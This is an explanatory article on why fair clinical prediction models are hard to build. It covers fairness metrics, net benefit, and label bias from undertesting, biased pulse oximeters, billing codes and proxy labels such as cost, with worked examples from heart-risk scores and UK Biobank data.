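# Why building fair clinical machine learning models on biased or imbalanced data remains an unsolved problem

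## What does it mean for a clinical prediction model to be fair?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. Clinicians use the estimate to decide who should have a further test, a drug, closer observation or a place in a care programme. Models range from short equations with a handful of inputs to machine learning models that use hundreds. Many now run inside the electronic health record, the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, tests, prescriptions, notes and visits that hospitals keep for care and billing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), which reports a US government survey, found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Of the hospitals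 using it, 74% reported checking models for bias, and 57% reported checking most or all of them.

How to check a clinical prediction model for fairness is not fully settled. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as fair if neither its outputs nor the decisions that follow systematically disadvantage people by age, sex, ethnicity, income or a similar attribute. Few people would object to this definition, but it is hard to quantify. The same review found 63 different fairness metrics in use or proposed, only 19 of them designed for health care. Developers also have to work with hospital data in which illness goes unrecorded more often in some groups than in others, and some groups hardly appear.

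### From old records to a prescription

To help prevent heart disease, doctors offer healthy people statins, which lower cholesterol, based on their estimated risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. American doctors long estimated this risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, published in 2013. The American Heart Association introduced a successor, PREVENT, in 2023.

Researchers need records at least ten years old to build or test such a score. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, used the records of 193,885 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large American health system. The members were aged 40 to 75 and in 2013 had no cardiovascular disease, diabetes or recent statin prescription. The features, meaning the facts known at the start, included age, sex, cholesterol, blood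 pressure, smoking and kidney function. The label, meaning the recorded outcome that a model has to predict, was a hospital or billing code for a heart attack or stroke, or a death from coronary disease, within the following decade. The researchers found such an outcome for 6,528 people.

Lee and colleagues were testing two finished scores. A developer starting afresh would use the same material to fit a new one. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, set the task out in the usual notation: x stands for a patient's features, y for the label (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and f(x) for the risk score, a number between 0 and 1. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the f with the smallest average error over all N patients:

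minimise (1/N) × Σ loss(y, f(x))

A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A patient with a score of 10% who has a heart attack adds 2.3 to the sum, and a patient with the same score who stays well adds 0.1. The formula has no term for groups. Each patient counts once, so a group that makes up 2% of the records supplies 2% of the terms in the sum.

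The result is a risk score, which changes nothing until a threshold links it to an action. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* gives the thresholds in the 2026 American guideline, which adopted PREVENT. Below a ten-year risk of 3%, the advice is mostly about lifestyle. From 3%, doctor and patient discuss a statin, from 5% the doctor should start one, and from 10% it should be a high-intensity one. The calculator may be on a web page or inside the health record, where developers can also link it to an electronic reminder to prescribe, as *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* notes.

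### Counting the mistakes

A threshold splits patients into those the model flags and those it does not, and both groups will include mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, meaning that they have the outcome or will have it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not ill | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 patients, 200 are ill, so the base rate, or prevalence, is 20%. Sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the model flags, is 160 of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of patients without the illness whom it flags, is 160 of 800, or 20%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is 160 of 320, or 50%. Accuracy is 80%, but a model that flagged nobody would also reach 80%.

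Sensitivity and positive predictive value both use the same 160 people and are easy to confuse. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that sensitivity is calculated among people with the outcome, which nobody knows on the day of the prediction. Positive predictive value is calculated among the people the model flagged, and the doctor can see the flag when she makes her decision.

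Totals like these can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 150 of the 200 ill patients belong to one group and the model flags 135 of them, while the other 50 belong to a second group and the model flags 25. The overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it is 90% in the first group and 50% in the second.

### Ranking patients and stating their risk

The grid above, which statisticians call a confusion table, depends on the threshold, unlike the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a random ill patient has a higher score than a random patient without the illness, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. The 200 ill and 800 other patients form 160,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the ill patient had the higher score in 128,000 of them.

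AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it doesn't measure whether their values are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model for ovarian tumours whose AUROC is 0.91. Dividing all its risks by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below any sensible threshold for major surgery. The division ruins the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. In a calibrated model, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

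In the Kaiser records, for example, the two heart scores had practically the same AUROC, 0.725 for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 0.723 for PREVENT. But among people whom the Pooled Cohort Equations placed at 10% risk or more, the average predicted risk was 16.8% and the observed rate was 8.0%. In PREVENT's top group, the predicted risk was 12.0% and the observed rate was 11.6%.

Lee and colleagues argue against concluding that PREVENT is simply the better calibrated score. Nearly half the cohort filled a statin prescription during the ten years, and the drug presumably prevented some of the events. Among people who never took a statin, the older equations came closer (17.0% predicted, 13.3% observed in the top group), while PREVENT underestimated risk (12.1% predicted, 17.5% observed). A doctor deciding whether to start a statin wants to know the patient's risk without it. However, the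 untreated group's observed risk is inflated, because someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to fill a prescription beforehand and so tends to land in that group. Even so, a model can only be calibrated to a particular outcome under a particular pattern of care.

When a model's calibration changes, its decision thresholds also have to change. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), PREVENT's risk estimates are 40% to 50% lower than those of the older equations, and a 3% threshold on PREVENT qualifies about as many American adults for a discussion of statins as a 5% threshold did on the older equations.

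### Criteria for groups

Most fairness criteria require one of these quantities to be the same in every group. A denotes the patient's group, Y the label, S the risk score and Ŷ the flag, which is 1 if the score reaches the threshold.

Demographic parity asks the model to flag each group at the same rate, for any two groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Health researchers seldom want demographic parity. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) observe in *What is Fair?* that many diseases are more common in some groups than in others, as multiple sclerosis is in women, and that a model that made no mistakes would then violate the criterion. Its one advantage is that the formula does not use the label Y, so a researcher who distrusts the recorded diagnoses can still compute it.

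Equalized odds asks for the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1, which requires equal sensitivity across groups. The model with 90% sensitivity in one group and 50% in the other fails it badly. The choice between equal opportunity and equalized odds depends on which errors cause harm. Gao and colleagues cite COVID-19 screening in emergency departments as a case for equalized odds, since a missed infection leaves a patient without monitoring and a false alarm brings needless tests. Matos and colleagues advise against combining the true and false positive rates into a single equalized-odds figure, which is hard to interpret. Both criteria count patients as ill if they were recorded as ill, whether or not the record is correct.

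The remaining family concerns what a score means. Calibration within groups requires

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

so that a 20% risk is a 20% risk whoever the patient is. Good calibration overall does not guarantee this, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, give the example of the Framingham Offspring score for type 2 diabetes, which underestimated risk in Black Americans and overestimated it in White Americans. A coarser relative, predictive parity, asks only for equal positive predictive value among flagged patients.

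Researchers often compare AUROC between groups as well. Matos and colleagues recommend this comparison, but Pfohl and colleagues warn that it can mislead, because an AUROC computed within one group does not measure whether the model ranks that group's ill patients below another group's healthy patients. The ranking across groups is what matters when patients from all groups compete for the same places in a programme.

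A model can be made equal across groups by making it worse for the group it serves better. Cutting the first group's sensitivity from 90% to 50% would satisfy equal opportunity perfectly but benefit nobody. Critics call this levelling down. Worst-group performance doesn't reward it, because it measures only how well the model works for the group it serves worst. In the example, that group's sensitivity is 50%, and it rises only if the model flags more of the group's ill patients. Matos and colleagues lean towards a related idea, a minimum acceptable performance for every group, over parity regardless of the consequences.

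Individual fairness requires similar patients to receive similar scores and does not involve comparing groups. Applying it requires a definition of "similar", and medicine has no agreed measure of similarity. Only two of the 63 metrics in the review by Matos and colleagues measure individual fairness.

### What the patient gets out of it

All the criteria so far describe predictions. Net benefit is an attempt to count what the predictions are worth, by setting the good done by correct treatment against the harm of needless treatment. The trick is to read the exchange rate off the threshold. A doctor who treats everyone above a risk of t must regard a patient at exactly t as a toss-up, which means that t times the benefit of treating an ill person equals (1 − t) times the harm of treating a healthy one. The harm is therefore worth t/(1 − t) of the benefit, and

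net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of ill patients flagged, FP the number of others flagged, and N the number of patients. Van Calster and colleagues use a 10% threshold for extensive surgery on ovarian tumours, which amounts to accepting nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

At a 10% threshold, the model's net benefit for the 1,000 patients in the table would be 0.160 − 0.160 × 1/9, or about 0.142. Treating everyone would give 0.200 − 0.800 × 1/9, or 0.111, and treating nobody would give 0. The model's advantage over treating everyone, 0.031, is equivalent to 31 more correct treatments per 1,000 patients with no increase in needless treatments. If a needless treatment did as much harm as a correct treatment did good, the same 320 flags would have a net benefit of 0.

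Net benefit needs an adjustment before anyone compares groups with it. Its ceiling is the base rate, and a policy of treating nobody comes out at zero in every group, although such a policy is plainly worse for a group with more disease. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore put the base rate π back in:

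subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the treatment's effectiveness, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete cure). They tried the formula on a model that refers people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme, using data from 477,558 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research database. On a scale where 10,000 means no burden from the disease, Asian participants scored 9,380 with no programme and 9,435 with the model, while White participants scored 9,801 and 9,808. Both groups gained, and the gap between them shrank by 48 points. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but made both groups worse off.

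That calculation assumes that everyone above the threshold gets the treatment and that it works equally well in each group. Ordinary care does not meet these assumptions. *Impact of Guideline-Directed Statin Prescriptions on Cardiovascular Outcomes by Race*, an analysis of 270,079 patients without cardiovascular disease in one private health system, found that doctors had prescribed a statin to 13.6% of Black patients and 19.0% of White patients. These rates are unadjusted, and some of the difference may reflect differences in risk. But if doctors act on the same score less often in one group, even a perfectly calibrated model will lead to more preventive treatment for the other group and can widen an existing gap in health.

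Conversely, predictions may look fairer while patients end up about as well off as before. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. It recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable, when the risk is 2% or more. A 2022 revision replaced race with two other features, and sensitivity became more equal between Black children and other children. The paper then traces what would follow for each child (catheter, antibiotics, a resistant or untreated infection) and values each outcome using its monetary cost. The average expected value barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on a scale up to 1.

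They conclude that a model can make fair predictions without producing fair outcomes, which seems right. Their evidence that outcomes did not become more equal is weaker, because the gap in expected value between the groups fell by more than half, from 0.015 to 0.007. The change was not statistically significant, but they compared recommendations for only 292 children. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports a similar result for a model of prolonged opioid use, where retraining raised the AUROC but the net benefit remained uneven across patient groups.

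### Three different faults

The remedy for an unfair model depends heavily on which of three things has gone wrong.

The labels may be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a commercial algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for it. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify for extra help, and adding more records of the same kind would have repeated the error.

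Even when the labels are accurate, the data may include too few patients from some groups. Only 1.6% of the people in the UK Biobank diabetes data were Black, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found that all their main models gave predictions that were too extreme for Black participants. More data from Black people would help here.

Fairness criteria may also conflict, in which case neither better labels nor more patients will resolve the conflict. For example, if 30% of one group and 10% of another are ill, a model with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate in both groups has a positive predictive value of 63% in the first and 31% in the second.

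## How do health records misstate who is ill?

A diagnosis enters a health record after someone falls ill, sees a doctor and has a test, and the doctor interprets the result, writes a note and enters a code. Years later, a developer chooses that code as the label for a model. Illness can be missed at any of these steps. If it were missed equally often for everyone, a model would underestimate risk but could still rank patients correctly. Label bias occurs when illness is missed more often in some groups than in others, so that equally ill people end up with different records.

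Suppose a disease affects 200 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups, and doctors record 160 of those cases in the first group and 80 in the second. The recorded base rates are then 16% and 8%. A model that fits these labels perfectly gives the second group half the average risk of the first. It also passes a calibration check within each group, because the check uses the same labels. Leaving false diagnoses aside, for a patient with features x,

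P(recorded | x) = P(ill | x) × P(recorded | ill, x)

Standard training estimates the probability on the left, while the doctor wants to know P(ill | x).

Label bias may do more harm than a shortage of data. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets, either removing members of the disadvantaged group or flipping that group's positive labels to negative, and left the test data unaltered. Removing people led to less discrimination than earlier studies had suggested. Flipping labels could do far more harm, especially when group membership could be predicted from other features. Five of the datasets covered subjects such as income and credit and two consisted of medical images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospital records.

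### Reaching a doctor and getting a test

Health records contain no diagnosis for people who do not see a doctor. Perets, Stagno and colleagues reviewed 116 empirical articles in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, and they cite a finding that lesbian and gay patients at five American health centres had a lower rate of preventive cervical screening than bisexual and heterosexual patients. If a developer treats a missing diagnosis as the absence of disease, the unscreened patients will be labelled healthy in the training data.

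Developers often try to avoid this by keeping only patients with plenty of data, but that selects for sick people. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, counted the entries for 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and compared the counts with the anaesthetists' standard rating of each patient's health. Patients in class 4, who have a life-threatening illness, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

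A doctor's decision to order a test is itself informative about the patient. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) used the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year to try to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, knowing only that a doctor had ordered the test helped to predict survival. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing (the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors had ordered the test) predicted survival better than the result did.

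Agniel and colleagues found that patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, lower than that of patients tested at 4 pm whose counts were abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they already think the patient is sick.

Agniel and colleagues argue against treating this pattern as noise, since a model that takes it into account can predict better. That is reasonable when the outcome is death, which is recorded whether or not a doctor suspected anything. It is riskier when the outcome is a diagnosis that requires a test. Such diagnoses are called selective labels because the outcome is known only for patients whom clinicians chose to test or treat. A model can then score well by learning whom doctors test. The Boston analysis adjusted for age, sex and race, so its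 result concerns medical suspicion in general. Suspicion biases the labels when doctors test one group less readily than another that is equally ill.

### When the instrument errs

Patients who do get a test may still get a wrong result. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen saturation by shining red and infrared light through a fingertip and measuring how much the tissue absorbs. Melanin also absorbs some of the light. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes experiments on live pigs in which pigment made the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen.

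Hospital data published in 2020 drew wide attention to pulse oximeters missing low oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients. The comparison paired oximeter readings of 92% to 96% saturation with arterial blood samples, which are more accurate. At one American university hospital, the blood sample showed a saturation below 88% in 11.7% of these readings for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the shares were 17.0% and 6.2%. A later analysis of more than 128,000 paired readings from three American medical centres, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised, also found that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in patients who identified as Black.

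Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, so *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) measured skin tone with a handheld instrument in 903 patients in English intensive care units. The study tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had lent to people with COVID-19 at home. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin. This small difference matters because the guidance for patients was to seek help at a reading of 94% or below. When true oxygen saturation was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, depending on the model, and in 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin.

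False alarms became rarer as skin got darker. The devices thus erred in one direction, and a small upward shift pushed many readings past a fixed threshold. The participants were critically ill and on ventilators, so error rates may differ for people at home. The researchers did not evaluate hospitals' bedside monitors.

An oximeter's error can distort a diagnosis. Sleep laboratories commonly count a breathing disturbance only if the oximeter registers a 4% fall in oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports an analysis of two American cohorts by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham. The share of visible airflow disturbances that met the oxygen criterion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other.

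Fewer real drops in oxygen could in principle explain this, but scoring by the heart's response showed no comparable racial difference. The heart-rate score also predicted cardiovascular events or death among Black participants in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with these outcomes. These findings make measurement error the more likely explanation but do not prove it. A developer who trained a model on the resulting diagnoses would see nothing wrong, because the doctors had applied the criterion correctly.

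### What doctors write down

In 2022 Michael Sun and colleagues at the University of Chicago searched 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients for negative descriptions such as "aggressive" or "noncompliant". Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of White patients of having at least one such description in their notes, after adjustment for health and social characteristics. This search cannot show whether doctors judged the same behaviour differently or had more strained encounters with some patients. In either case, a model trained on the notes is trained on words whose frequency varies with the patient's group. Labels extracted from text, such as radiology reports, also miss whatever the writer left out.

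There is less evidence on this step than on missing data. Perets and colleagues found that researchers had studied problems in the data much more often than clinicians' unconscious bias. They also caution that some studies only document a difference in disease rates between groups, which does not establish its cause.

Diagnosis codes can also be misleading, partly because hospitals and practices use them for billing. Agniel and colleagues point out that a diabetes code gives the date of the diagnosis rather than its onset, and that the code for a visit may depend more on what the insurer will pay for than on why the patient came. They cite a finding that financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. If a model's training data spanned that change, part of the apparent rise in depression would be due to increased screening.

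A diagnosis code may also mean different things in different groups. *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* (Parsons, Girwar and colleagues, 2026) used the diagnoses of 112,872 patients of Dutch general practices to predict hospital admissions the following year. A cancer diagnosis affected the prediction more for patients with a non-Western migration background than for Dutch patients. The researchers suggest that this may reflect inequalities in cancer diagnosis and care. Later diagnosis, at a more advanced stage, would produce such a pattern, but so would a different mix of cancers. Standard fairness metrics did little to reveal this difference, since they showed a modest bias in favour of the non-Western patients.

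### Choosing what to predict

Even when a health record is complete and accurate, the developer must still choose which label the model will predict. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that it was biased against Black patients. *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the American health policy organisation KFF, describes the algorithm as widely used.

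A study of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital examined an algorithm that predicted each patient's spending for the coming year from past insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically considered patients who scored above the 97th percentile for a programme of extra care. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm was well calibrated as a predictor of cost in both groups.

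The researchers found the disparity by counting chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more than White patients. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

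The count of chronic illnesses also came from the record, so it may have missed some. If doctors had overlooked more illness in Black patients, the true disparity would have been larger than the one measured. Blood tests and blood pressure readings, which do not depend on a diagnosis code, showed a disparity in the same direction.

Obermeyer's team then trained new models on the same features, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The team and the algorithm's manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost. In a national dataset, this label shrank the gap in chronic illness between Black patients and less sick white patients with the same score by 84%.

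This is one of the field's clear successes. It worked without a special fairness method because the database already contained a better label, but changing the label cannot recover a disease that nobody recorded.

### Testing everyone's blood

UK Biobank can be used to count some of the missing cases. Between 2006 and 2010 it took blood from its volunteers under a fixed protocol, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied 186,449 of these participants, all with general-practice records for at least the year before they enrolled. They looked for blood sugar in the diabetes range, reduced kidney function according to two separate markers, and haemoglobin low enough to indicate anaemia. They then searched each person's earlier diagnoses, prescriptions and answers at enrolment for any sign of the condition.

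| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a value in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Share of them with no record of the condition | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of the unrecorded who gained a record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |

A lack of testing explains only part of this. General practitioners retested between 85% and 97% of the unrecorded people during the following years, depending on the condition, but an abnormal result often did not lead to a diagnosis code or a prescription. Within a year of the first abnormal result, 81% of people in the diabetes range had a record, compared with 37% for kidney disease and 38% for anaemia. Among people who still had no record when they had a second abnormal result at least 90 days later, only 36% gained one for kidney disease and 24% for anaemia in the following year.

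The gap also appears outside UK Biobank. Jeong and colleagues cite an audit in England and Wales in which 30% of people who met the laboratory criteria for moderate to severe kidney disease had no code for it. In five other countries, 62% to 96% of people with moderate disease had no recorded diagnosis.

Jeong and colleagues do not treat one abnormal blood test as a diagnosis, however, because reduced kidney function must persist to count as chronic kidney disease, and a low haemoglobin may recover by itself. Some volunteers gave blood again in 2012 or 2013. Among those who still had no recorded diagnosis, the repeat result was also in the disease range for 10 of 23 people who first had diabetes-range blood sugar, 43 of 61 with reduced kidney function and 117 of 452 with low haemoglobin. These figures probably understate persistence, since people whose condition persisted were more likely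 to be diagnosed in the meantime and so be left out of the comparison.

Over half of the anaemia cases had haemoglobin within 0.5 grams per decilitre of the threshold, and a doctor may have reasonably decided that such a value needed no diagnosis. That explanation is less plausible for severe cases. Of the people whose haemoglobin was at least 2 grams per decilitre below the threshold, 52% had no record of anaemia at enrolment, and only 54% of those had one added within five years.

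### Which way the error runs

Among UK Biobank participants with low haemoglobin, those who were white or least deprived were less likely to have anaemia on record. Accounts of label bias usually describe the opposite, with doctors overlooking illness more often in poor and minority patients. In the most deprived fifth, 45% already had a record of anaemia, compared with 34% in the least deprived fifth. The figures were 57% for non-white participants and 36% for white participants.

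The same pattern continued after enrolment. Of the people without a record, 36% of the most deprived and 25% of the least deprived gained one within five years, as did 44% of non-white and 30% of white participants. More severe anaemia does not explain this, because the typical shortfall in haemoglobin was the same in all these groups. Inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease, which are more common in non-white participants, explained little of the ethnic difference. Removing the codes for these disorders reduced it from 14 to 11 percentage points.

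Jeong and colleagues cannot say why the groups differed. More frequent contact with doctors might partly explain it, since people with a recent blood count were also more likely to gain a record of the disease. The data also cannot establish that the deprived and non-white participants were diagnosed at an earlier stage of the disease.

For diabetes, by contrast, non-white participants with test results in the diabetes range were slightly less likely than white ones to have the condition recorded (78% against 82%). Among those without a record, doctors also seemed slower to diagnose non-white participants, but this difference was no longer clear after adjustment for severity. For kidney disease, neither ethnicity nor deprivation made a clear difference to how soon the condition was recorded. Women with reduced kidney function were less likely than men to have it recorded (64% against 72%),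 but women with low haemoglobin were more likely than men to have that recorded (40% against 34%).

A developer who assumed that doctors underdiagnose minority patients, and raised those patients' risk estimates to compensate, would therefore make an anaemia model worse in UK Biobank. Developers need to measure the direction of label bias separately for each condition. The direction may also vary by country. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the British public, and they can see a doctor for free, so the anaemia result is weak evidence about the United States.

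### What a model learns from incomplete labels

Jeong and colleagues next examined how much incomplete labels harm a model for case finding, the task of choosing whom to test among people without a diagnosis. They gave every model the same features, drawn mainly from the year before enrolment, and varied only the label. The first label marked people who had a record of the condition, and the second marked people with no record whose blood value was in the disease range. A third covered people who met either criterion, and a fourth marked those who gained a record within the next five years.

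The researchers then ranked people whom the models had not seen and who had no record, and supposed that a clinic tested the top 10%. With gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, the models found this many cases per 1,000 tests:

| Label used in training | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing record | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Record or blood value | 18.9 | 14.3 | 76.3 |
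| Record within five years | 20.8 | 15.5 | 67.7 |
| Blood value | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |

Models trained on existing records instead of blood values found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia. The shortfall for anaemia grew to 48% when only haemoglobin below 11 grams per decilitre counted as a case, so borderline results do not explain the missed cases.

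The result depends somewhat on the type of model. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, had similar shortfalls of 22% for diabetes and 21% for anaemia. It had none for kidney disease, apparently because the model trained on blood values had only about 500 positive cases and too many sparse features to learn from. After the researchers removed the columns that counted past diagnosis codes, a 17% shortfall appeared for kidney disease as well.

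The choice of label also changed who would get a test. The diabetes model trained on records selected 26% of the non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, and the one trained on blood values selected 74%. Training on blood values raised sensitivity in this group from 32% to 89%, while the positive predictive value stayed at about 3%. Sensitivity among white participants was 18% with either label, so the entire improvement in sensitivity for diabetes came from non-white participants. In the anaemia models, sensitivity rose from 25% to 43% among people under 55 and from 12% to 23% among men.

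The study measured neither the cost of the test nor the effect of treatment, so it can't show whether testing three quarters of a group to find diabetes in 3% of those tested is good policy. The blood marker may also be biased. It estimates average blood sugar over recent months, and Jeong and colleagues cite evidence that it is higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. Part of the apparent excess of undiagnosed diabetes could therefore be measurement error, as with the oximeters.

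### Later diagnoses as a test

Researchers usually have no independent blood test to check a model against, so they check it against who later receives a diagnosis. Jeong and colleagues could check models both ways, and for anaemia the two methods ranked the models in opposite order.

The anaemia model trained on blood values had an AUROC of 0.710 when judged by haemoglobin at enrolment, compared with 0.628 for the model trained on diagnoses over the next five years. The ranking reversed when the models were judged by who received a diagnosis within five years, with AUROCs of 0.634 and 0.696 respectively. A team with access only to later diagnoses would therefore have chosen the model that was worse at finding anaemia. The kidney disease models showed the same reversal, with smaller differences. The two diabetes models were about equally good at detecting high blood sugar at enrolment, presumably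 because doctors record diabetes quickly and almost completely.

A model that predicts new diagnoses can also appear to forecast a disease when it has detected one that the patient already has. Among participants whose diabetes was first recorded in the year after enrolment, 48% were already in the diabetes range when they enrolled. Jeong and colleagues mention a related problem with a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model performed much worse when researchers evaluated it only on the period before treatment began, so part of its accuracy had come from clinicians having already recognised the disease.

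### Correcting the label with some measurements

The blood samples also allowed a test of a statistical correction. Let g be the probability that a person with given features has a record of the condition, and c the probability that such a person has a record if they have the condition. The probability that someone without a record nevertheless has the condition is then

g(1 − c) / (c(1 − g))

Suppose two people each have a 20% chance of having a disease recorded, and neither has a recorded diagnosis. If doctors record 80% of cases among people like the first, the chance that this person has an unrecorded case is about 6%. If they record only 40% of cases among people like the second, the chance is about 38%. A model trained on records alone would rank the two equally.

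Jeong and colleagues estimated c from the blood samples and applied the correction to models that did not use past diagnosis codes. For anaemia, the correction raised the number of cases found per 1,000 tests from 56.8 to 74.1 with logistic regression, about the same as training directly on blood values (73.3). With gradient boosting, it raised the number from 67.1 to 80.7, more than half of the improvement achieved by direct training (89.7). The correction also helped with kidney disease, but for diabetes it improved only the logistic model, and direct training still did better.

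A hospital is unlikely to have blood values for everyone, so the researchers repeated the comparison with measurements for a random 10% of the training participants. For anaemia, the correction found 61.6 cases per 1,000 tests and direct training found 66.1, compared with 56.8 from records alone. For diabetes and kidney disease, the two methods did not differ reliably. Both methods still require measuring the disease independently in some patients, so a developer who has only the record must make an assumption about c.

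## Can a model learn about illness that was never recorded?

Leaving false diagnoses aside, the recorded rate of a disease is its true rate multiplied by the chance that an ill patient's disease is recorded. Suppose the records show a disease in 100 of every 1,000 patients. Doctors may have recorded all of 100 ill patients at one hospital and half of 200 at another. If the patients' other recorded features also match, the two hospitals have identical files. An algorithm working only from these files will estimate the same true rate for both hospitals and be wrong about at least one. A larger dataset would allow a more precise estimate of the 10% recorded rate but would not help separate it into its two factors, which is why statisticians say the true rate is not identified.

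Knowing more about each patient, such as whether they smoke, does not solve the problem of unrecorded illness. If 12% of smokers and 6% of non-smokers have a recorded diagnosis, smokers may have the disease twice as often, or it may be equally common in both groups and doctors may be twice as likely to find it in smokers. The records alone don't show which patients are at higher risk, but they do show that at least 12% of the smokers are ill.

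This limit has been proved, and no algorithm can remove it, but it applies only when a developer has nothing except features and recorded outcomes. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, then try to get around the limit by adding hospital data on test history and the stage of the disease at diagnosis. Other corrections add an assumption about how doctors find illness, or a figure from outside the hospital. Each correction works only to the extent that the data or assumption it adds is accurate.

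### Untested patients counted as healthy

Many diagnoses are selective labels, available only for patients who had a laboratory test. Developers of models for sepsis and hospital infections commonly label untested patients as healthy, because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to the much larger untested group.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examined what happens when doctors also test some groups more than others. They call a difference in testing rates between groups disparate censorship:

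P(tested | A = a) ≠ P(tested | A = b)

A difference in testing rates between groups may be harmless if one group is sicker than the other. Undertesting, where doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, is more worrying. A model trained on the resulting labels may underestimate risk in the undertested group, and doctors who follow its advice will then test that group even less.

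Undertesting a group does not always make a model worse for that group. Chang and colleagues simulated patients whose true condition they knew and used AUROC to compare how well models ranked patients in each group. When the group with more disease was undertested, the AUROC gap between the groups grew with the number of missed cases. When the group with less disease was undertested, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even with nearly all of that group's cases missing. If two groups have the same features and the same relation between features and disease, there should in theory be no gap, because the model cannot tell the groups apart. These results apply to ranking, not calibration.

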